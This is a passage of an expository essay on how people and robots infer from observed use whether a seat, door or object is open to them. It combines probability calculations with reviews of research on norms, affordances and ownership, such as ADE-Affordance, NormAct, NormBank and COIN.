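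Someone can reserve a chair by quietly asking a neighbour to save it, and the chair will still look exactly like a free one. Neither a camera nor a newcomer's close inspection would reveal the difference. But the neighbour knows, so it is worth asking whether the seat is taken, which takes almost no effort.

### Counting chairs with cards

When a reservation is visibly marked, the newcomer can change the reference class from all chairs, or one chair's history, to chairs with a card on them. If readers in several libraries have avoided every such chair, that record applies even to a chair on which the librarian put a card five minutes ago.

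Suppose the newcomer has learned that 95% of reserved chairs have a card, and that one free chair in a thousand also has one because somebody forgot to remove it. Seeing a card then multiplies the odds of permission by

0.001/0.95 = 1/950

With starting odds of 39 to 1, this leaves a probability of about 4%. One glance at the card gives as much evidence as 14 unused opportunities.

The difficulty is knowing which features to record. A chair may have a card, a coat or a cushion on it, stand near a radiator, face the window or have a scratch on its back. Ten such yes-or-no features divide chairs into 1,024 kinds, so the newcomer will have no record of most kinds, because they will never occur among forty chairs. Even "has a card on it" may be too broad, since a card could say "wet paint" or "please try me". Reading the card solves that problem, but only for someone who understands the words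 and knows that they apply to the chair.

### Exceptions in photographs

Computer programs that recognise objects in pictures face a simple form of the newcomer's problem, because they mainly identify an object's type. *Visual Affordance and Function Understanding* (Hassanin, Khan and Tahtali, 2018), a survey of the field, notes that a program will still recognise an occupied or broken chair as a chair, although a person cannot sit on it. The survey also mentions that a healthy person should not take a seat meant for disabled people, a prohibition that depends on who sits down.

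Chuang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Act Properly*, tried to teach a program about exceptions. One example is a chair with a purse on it, which someone has probably reserved. They use "affordance" more broadly than Gibson did, to cover what is socially acceptable as well as what is physically possible.

They first made a list by type. Online workers named the five most typical actions for each of 150 kinds of object, and the researchers chose three actions to study: sitting, running and grasping. This produced a list of the kinds of thing people sit on, and similar lists for running and grasping. Annotators then went through about 10,000 photographs from a collection called ADE20K and marked the exceptions, meaning objects that normally suit the action but did not in that particular scene. For each exception they chose one of five reasons:

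- the object no longer works properly
- something is physically in the way
- the action would be dangerous
- the action would be socially awkward
- the action is strictly forbidden

They also wrote down an explanation and a likely consequence. For grasping a purse that a woman is holding, the explanation might be that people can't take other people's property, and the consequence that the thief could go to jail.

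In the resulting dataset, ADE-Affordance, 23.2% of the objects of sittable types were exceptions for sitting, and 52.2% of the photographs contained at least one. These figures include seats that are blocked or dangerous as well as seats that people may not use. Chuang and colleagues also picked photographs that contained many of the listed kinds of object, so ordinary rooms may have fewer exceptions. But if real scenes are similar, a newcomer who expects one exception in forty is too confident.

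The simplest program Chuang and colleagues tested looks up an object's type and ignores the photograph. It reports that people can sit on everything on the list and on nothing else. The researchers scored programs by their average accuracy over seven categories: the action is fine, the action never suits this type of object, and the five kinds of exception. Because the lookup never reports an exception, it gets zero in those five categories and can average at most 2/7, or about 0.286. It scored 0.281 for sitting.

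Measuring accuracy over all the objects in the photographs would have hidden this. Exceptions for sitting were only 4.33% of those objects, which included things nobody would ever sit on. A program could miss every exception and still be right about nearly 96% of the objects, much as the pooled count was right about 39 chairs out of 40.

The researchers' own model takes context into account. It starts with a numerical description of each object, based on its type and appearance, and links any two objects whose outlines touch. It then updates each description three times using those of the linked objects, so the purse can change the prediction for the chair underneath it. It also uses a description of the whole photograph. This model scored 0.461.

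The model kept most of its improvement without the links, scoring 0.428 with only each object's type and appearance and the photograph as a whole. When the researchers withheld the object's type from the full model, the score fell to 0.341. Type therefore helps the program spot the exceptions, even though identifying something as a chair does not settle whether to sit on it.

All these scores depend on people having already outlined and labelled every object. When software also did the outlining and labelling, the context model scored 0.162 and the lookup 0.098. A robot would have to rely on software for this, so it may miss the purse altogether.

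### Questions about norms

Later tests use models that process both images and text and have learned about norms from huge amounts of writing. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed such models short first-person videos and asked them to choose the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right on 53.7% of the 1,853 questions, compared with 92.4% for people. Everyone who checked the answers was from the United States, so some customs the benchmark presents as general may be American.

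The researchers then reviewed the models' written reasoning on 100 of the tasks. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene. A model that reasons wrongly about norms could describe the coat on the chair correctly and still recommend sitting there.

In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models on simpler stories about five norms, including offering a seat to an elderly person. The questions included whether a character had broken the norm and whether anyone had scolded them for it. The models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly when the stories were given as text and 83.58% when they were given as four-panel comic strips. The seat norm was the hardest for the models to understand in the comic strips, although the researchers suspect that the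 strips did not show it well. They left permissions and institutional rules, which would include the library's card, to future work.

In both tests, the question signals to the model that a norm is at stake, but a reader looking for a seat gets no such signal.

### Errands with an unstated norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models an ordinary errand in a simulated home or public place, with a picture of the scene and a list of possible actions, but did not mention the norm that applied. The models could complete each errand with or without violating it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned what to do in 550 scenes, 50 for each of eleven kinds of errand.

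The models achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but complied with the norm in 24.7%. The test measures whether the models use norms they may already know. It includes no record of how often people do anything, so it does not show how well the models would learn a norm from frequency.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the errands, first with a general reminder, such as a request to respect others' privacy, and then with the specific rule. The table shows how often the models complied on the errands most like the reading room's reservations and across all eleven kinds.

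| Errand | No reminder | General reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a drink without taking a host's belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Resting, but offering an elder the seat first | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |
| Collecting something without jumping the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Finding a ball without entering a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| All eleven kinds | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

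The errands are not equally hard to pass. A model complied with the norm about belongings as long as it picked nothing up, even if it never got a drink. Models both complied and asked the host for a drink in only 34.0% of trials without a reminder, and in 59.3% when told the rule. For the seat, a model had to speak to the elder and offer the seat before sitting down, so one that politely remained standing and said nothing would fail. Even so, 7.3% is low for a custom that models can describe when asked, and stating the rule raised the rate only to about half.

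Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help to find out what was missing. Without help, it complied in 21.6% of trials. Adding the five most relevant entries a search program found in NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular situations, raised the rate only to 24.5%. Describing the relevant facts of the scene raised it to 67.1%, almost as high as the 70.4% the model reached when told the rule.

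The description for the seat said only that an elderly person was present and that there was a limited resting place nearby. Other descriptions revealed more about the rule. The one for the bedroom errand told the model to consider whether it should go in, and the one for the drink errand said that the drink seemed to belong to someone else. Some of the improvement may have come from these hints. No one checked whether the five NormBank entries were relevant, so the small gain might reflect a poor search as much as the limits of general norms.

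Looking up similar cases worked better in Rezaei and colleagues' study. GPT-4o's score on new questions rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when it received the five most similar cases from the benchmark, but only to 41.3% when it received random ones. The similar cases showed what to do in such a scene, whereas the model must still work out how NormBank's rules apply to the picture. A newcomer would likewise learn more from seeing someone walk past a chair with a coat on it than from reading that people should respect one another's property.

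Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model, NormPredictor, to make that connection, using 1,100 artificial pictures, 100 for each of the eleven kinds of errand. It generated a short note for Gemini 3 Pro about the scene and the norm that probably applied. With these notes, Gemini complied in 50.2% of trials. However, NormPredictor was trained on the same kinds of errand as those in the trials, so it could have learned which norm usually goes with which errand without using the scene, much as the lookup in ADE-Affordance relied on an object's type.

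The researchers checked this by giving NormPredictor only the errand, without the picture, while Gemini still received everything. Gemini then complied in 36.7% of trials, more than without a note, but often only because it failed to do the errand. It achieved the goal and followed the norm in 15.8% of trials, compared with 19.5% without a note and 46.0% when NormPredictor had received the picture.

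## Uses open only to particular people

Suppose the newcomer looks round the reading room 100 times and sees somebody on the librarian's chair 70 times and on a given ordinary chair 40 times. If 40% of people want a chair and 95% of them would obey a prohibition, these observations multiply the odds of permission by about 10³⁹ for the ordinary chair and 10⁸⁵ for the librarian's. The newcomer would therefore have stronger evidence of permission for the librarian's chair, which readers may not use, than for the ordinary one.

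Separating the record by person reverses the ranking. Dozens of readers have sat on each ordinary chair, but only the librarian has sat on the librarian's chair, all 70 times. None of the 200 visitors to the desk sat on it. The 70 sittings are good evidence that the librarian may use the chair, but the newcomer wanted to know whether readers may use it.

### Counting people instead of uses

One repair is to count each person once, as Endress and Ahmed's ideal observer did with the woman in sunglasses. Few visitors would want to sit behind a desk, so suppose that demand among them is 2%. At 95% compliance, 200 visitors who stay off the chair multiply the odds that it is open to visitors by

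(0.98/0.999)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

Starting from even odds, that leaves a probability of about 2%, but only if the newcomer leaves the librarian out. Including the librarian as one more person, whose use multiplies the odds by 20, raises the probability to about 30%. Counting people keeps one frequent user from dominating the record, but it still treats the librarian and the visitors as a single group.

The table shows why no number of different users is enough to establish that an object is open to everyone.

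| Object | Uses | Different users | Open to a stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary library chair | 40 | 38 | Yes |
| Librarian's chair | 70 | 1 | No |
| Family's sofa | 300 | 4 | No |
| Public bench installed this morning | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The sofa has more users than the bench, but a stranger may sit only on the bench. At 95% compliance, four people on the sofa multiply the odds of permission by 160,000, and that calculation is sound for anyone who lives in the house. For a plumber who has come to mend a tap, the relevant evidence is whether other callers have sat there, and there is little of it because most of them never wanted to sit down. The bench's only user was probably a passer-by with no special claim to it, so that one use gives another passer-by more evidence of permission than 300 uses of the sofa would.

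The newcomer therefore needs evidence from users who are like them in whatever respect the rule depends on. Keeping a separate count for each group helps if the newcomer picks the right groups, but with too many groups the newcomer will infer restrictions that don't exist. Suppose one visitor in ten sits in a certain window seat, and 10 of the 200 visitors have red hair. The chance that no red-haired visitor has sat there is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even though the seat is open to all. With fifteen unrelated groups of that size, the chance that at least one group has never used the seat is over 99%.

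### Why a use is open only to some people

To choose the right groups, the newcomer has to guess why a use is restricted. Five reasons are common, and they differ in what it would take for someone else to gain permission.

| Reason | Example | How someone else could gain permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A reader's bicycle outside the library | Buy it |
| Role | The librarian's chair | Take over the desk |
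| Membership | A lounge for the library's supporters | Join |
| Need | A parking space for disabled people | Come to need it, and usually get a permit |
| Individual consent | A sofa in a private house | Receive an invitation |

A chair reserved for whoever is on duty at the library desk looks the same as one the librarian owns until the staff change. When the librarian goes on holiday and a colleague takes over, the chair gets a second user. A newcomer who counts individual users may think the rule is loosening, but counting by role would show that still only the person on duty uses the chair. If the librarian had owned it, the colleague might have brought another.

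A members' lounge can have hundreds of users and still be closed to a newcomer, and the members may look no different from anyone else. Permission based on need is even harder to track, because the same person's need can change. Someone with a broken leg may be entitled to a priority seat in March but not in June.

Consent is the hardest basis for permission to infer from a count of uses. Suppose a woman lends her bicycle to a friend every weekday for a month. Those twenty rides are no evidence that anyone else may borrow it, and if she changes her mind overnight, they no longer show that the friend may either. An observer would learn more from hearing the friend ask and the owner agree once, because that exchange would show that the friend may ride the bicycle today and that the owner is the person to ask.

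The right to use something also doesn't always include the right to let others use it. The bicycle's owner can lend it to anybody, but the librarian may sit behind the desk all day without having authority to offer the chair to a reader, because the chair belongs to the library.

### Siding with the owner

From an early age, children distinguish using a thing from having a right to it. Neary and Friedman (2013), in *Young Children Give Priority to Ownership*, asked 269 children and 154 adults to judge disputes over objects. In one story, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values*, a girl is using a crayon to make a card when the boy who owns it wants it back. Children aged three to seven sided with the owner, and did so more than adults.

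*Young Children Give Priority to Ownership* also reports that children aged four and older did not treat ownership as absolute. They disregarded the owner's rights when respecting them would have let someone come to harm. Their judgement thus took account of possible harm, which a record of who has used the crayon does not show.

The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment, in which two- and three-year-olds watched a puppet threaten to take an object or throw it in the bin. They did not mind if the object belonged to the puppet. Both age groups protested when it was their own, and the three-year-olds also protested when it belonged to someone else. The puppet made the same threats each time, so the children were responding to who owned the object.

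In the crayon story, the children knew who the owner was, so their answers don't show how they would identify an owner by watching. In other studies, children from about the age of two tend to assume that a toy belongs to the first person they see with it, even if somebody else plays with it next. This suggests that they don't identify owners mainly by counting uses either.

### Guessing owners from use

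A household robot that hears "bring me my cup" has to work out which cup the speaker owns. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in a simulated home with 34 objects and three residents: a father, a mother and their son. One method named as owner the person who had used an object most often. The table shows how often this method identified an object's owner or owners exactly.

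| How people used the object | Objects whose owners the method identified exactly |
|---|---|
| Only the owner used it | 100% |
| Others sometimes borrowed it | 73.3% |
| Several owners used it about equally | 11.1% |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers decided who owned each object and then arranged the records to fit, so in the first group only the owner ever touched it. The very low score for shared objects partly reflects a flaw in the method, which can name only one owner. The borrowed objects are the fairest test, and in about a quarter of those cases the most frequent user was not the owner.

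Hashimoto and colleagues' system, COIN, gives a language model the record of use and some background on the family, such as each person's occupation. The model scores each resident as a possible owner. COIN then lists the plausible owners, using a cut-off that should keep at least one true owner on the list at least 80% of the time. If ownership is still uncertain, it asks questions. COIN identified the owners exactly for 98.8% of the objects, but needed about 28 questions.

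Most of that success in this home came from asking the residents questions. Without questions, COIN's accuracy was 57.4%, lower than the 64.7% the simple count achieved over all 34 objects. Without the record of who used what, COIN still reached 98.8%, but it asked about four more questions.

Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, built a similar system for a real robot in an office. It records who handles each object, and gives more weight to drinking from a mug or picking it up than to standing near it. If one person repeatedly handles an object, the system tends to infer that this person owns it. It labels the object "shared" if the evidence points to several people, and "unknown" if the evidence is weak or conflicting. This applies the distinct-user count and usefully adds a label for uncertain cases.

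Counting uses by person works only if the robot can tell people apart. Huber and colleagues tested the system on three hours of sitcom footage, in which the characters changed clothes and passed objects around. It answered 84.3% of 30 questions about ownership correctly, but accuracy fell to 50.0% when the researchers swapped half of the identities. They also acknowledge that borrowing can make it unclear who owns an object.

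Even a correct label does not settle whether the robot may touch the object. "Shared" means that several of the people the robot has watched use the object, as a family shares its sofa. In the office tests, the robot only had to find Simba's backpack and stop within a metre of it, and Huber and colleagues leave picking things up to future work. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching household robots about people's possessions, lists ownership alongside the norms for how a robot should treat someone's belongings, since a robot could know who owns something and still treat it wrongly.

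### Learning rules and owners together

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, designed a robot that simultaneously learns who owns things and what it may do with them. It keeps general rules, such as "don't throw away anything that someone owns", separate from permissions for particular objects. For example, a person might let the robot handle all their possessions except a favourite pencil. The robot also stores the probability that each person owns each object. For a single object, these probabilities can add up to more than one, because people can own things jointly.

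The robot learns permissions mainly from what people tell it. When somebody stops it from picking up a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!", they convey that the robot must leave the mug alone because it belongs to Casey. From a series of such instructions, the robot looks for rules that cover the forbidden cases and as few of the allowed ones as possible. It treats anything no rule forbids as allowed, a default that Gaus and Nichols call natural liberty.

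Known rules also help it to identify owners, by Bayes' theorem:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a 30% probability to someone owning a particular mug, and it has two rules, one against throwing away owned things and one against throwing away red things. If a person forbids it to throw away the mug and the mug is blue, only ownership can explain the instruction, so the probability rises to 100%. If the mug is red, the rule about red things already explains the instruction, so the probability stays at 30%.

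The robot must also decide whether to revise its rules or its beliefs about who owns what. In Tan and colleagues' system, the robot looks for new rules if more than 10% of the instructions conflict with its current ones. Otherwise it keeps its current rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents, who owned five blocks each. When the robot knew all the owners and received a permission for every block, its rules gave the right answer 99.5% of the time. When it was unsure of the owners and received permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, it was right 76.1% of the time. Assuming everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

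In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, learning the rules from corrections as it went. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, whereas a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 15. When the task was to collect the blocks instead, the robot averaged 6.3 mistakes, compared with 8.75 for one that assumed everything was allowed. After collecting, its rules about what it was allowed to do were 97.5% accurate, but its beliefs about who owned the blocks were only 34.4% accurate, because the researchers had told it who owned a block only when one of the rules depended on that.

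The robot relied less on use than on instruction. In the simulation, agents touched their own blocks about a hundred times as often as other people's, a clearer pattern than real borrowing follows. The robot guessed each block's owner from its position, its colour and when each agent had last touched it. It also took the absence of a correction as confirmation that it was right. That was safe here because the researchers corrected every mistake, but it would be less safe in a library, where neighbours who see a stranger take a marked seat seldom object.

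A demonstration on a real robot, Baxter, showed another weakness. One user stopped Baxter from throwing away an object by claiming to own it, and Baxter later refused a second user's order to throw it away. When the second user claimed to be the sole owner, Baxter obeyed. A system that learns permission from what people tell it needs a way to judge who is entitled to give or refuse permission.

### Habit and duty in one label

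A list of owners doesn't show people's roles, because these depend on the setting and on what each person is doing there. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) attaches such conditions to the norms in the collection that Zhao and colleagues searched for help with Gemini's errands. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer, for example, but not for a barista at work. Spitting at the dentist's is out of place for the dentist, and also for a patient who is still checking in.

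The researchers gave paid annotators a setting and a behaviour, and asked when that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. The annotators answered by combining conditions such as the weather, the time of day, and the person's role, age, religion or current activity. These answers seem to be exactly what the newcomer needs to avoid confusing librarians with readers.

The difficulty is that each label covers both how often people do something and whether they may or must do it, and the two can differ. A behaviour is "expected" if duty requires it or if it is very likely, "okay" if it is permitted or moderately likely, and "unexpected" if it is forbidden, taboo or very unlikely. Annotators filled in a form about when a person would be "predicted or required" to do something.

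| Use | Label by frequency | Label by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reader sits on an ordinary chair | Okay | Okay |
| Reader sits on the forbidden steps | Okay | Unexpected |
| Reader leaves by the emergency exit in a fire drill held every ten years | Unexpected | Expected |
| Reader picks up the magnifying glass | Unexpected | Okay |

An annotator could defend either label in the last three rows, and a reader of the finished entry could not tell which meaning the annotator intended. Olson and Forbus's system avoids this by recording the two meanings separately.

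Ziems and colleagues intended their norms to be descriptive, not a record of permissions, and they warn against using them for advice or guidance. Independent evaluators judged only about half of a sample of the entries fully correct. Some disagreements arose from differences in what the annotators knew. One marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, while another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected.

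Confusing "unexpected" with "forbidden" matters most when a norm depends on a person's characteristics. About a quarter of the entries mention characteristics such as age, gender, religion or social class. If few people in a group do something, an annotator could correctly label it "unexpected" for them. A robot that took the label to mean "forbidden" would then treat a difference in habits as a rule against that group.

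### Which group a robot belongs to

A newcomer who is a reader can eventually learn which rules apply to readers. A robot that has sorted people into the right groups must still work out which group, if any, it belongs to. Suppose a library buys a delivery robot, and the building has a door that staff have used on 900 of 1,000 opportunities and that none of 500 readers has used. Let s be the probability that staff may use the door, r the probability that readers may, and w the probability that the library's rule for staff also covers the robot. If the robot otherwise falls under the rule for readers, the probability that it may use the door is

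ws + (1 − w)r

As the robot watches more people, s approaches 1 and r approaches 0, so the result approaches w, which is what the robot assumed about its own status at the start. Watching more people cannot improve that assumption, because staff and readers would use the door in the same way whether the library classed the robot as staff, as a reader or as neither.

Resemblance is a poor guide to w. Like the librarian, the robot works for the library, but it may be too wide for the corridor behind the door, or carry a camera that the library would not want there. The reasons for letting people do something also may not apply to the robot. For example, a library provides chairs because readers get tired, which the robot does not.

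Tests of artificial agents usually assume that the newcomer belongs to the community it watches. In NormGym, Li and colleagues place the newcomer under the same hidden norm as the agents it observes. Some of those norms reserve doors or seats for one social group, but the newcomer is still a member of the community, which a household robot may not be.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of simulated household robots, takes a more direct approach by giving the robot the house rules for the week. One set of episodes, about a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year, checks whether the robot follows norms it has been told. The robot doesn't have to infer these rules from behaviour, but it still has to work out whose wishes count. All the leading models tested did worst on episodes in which a request affected several people. In one episode from another set, a man asks the robot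 to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, who then asks about it. The robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies.

The library may also have no rule about robots, perhaps because its regulations are older than the robot. The robot would then have at most a weak permission to use the staff door, however many people go through it. It would have a strong permission only if somebody with the authority to give one decided to do so.

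Who can permit a restricted use depends on the reason for the restriction. A library can let a robot through the staff door, but it cannot let the robot search a reader's bag. A reader can send the robot to fetch her own coat, but not someone else's.

The robot may need permission even to keep a separate count for each person, since it must recognise people to do so. Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone their robot observed, because the data it stored could be used to identify them again.
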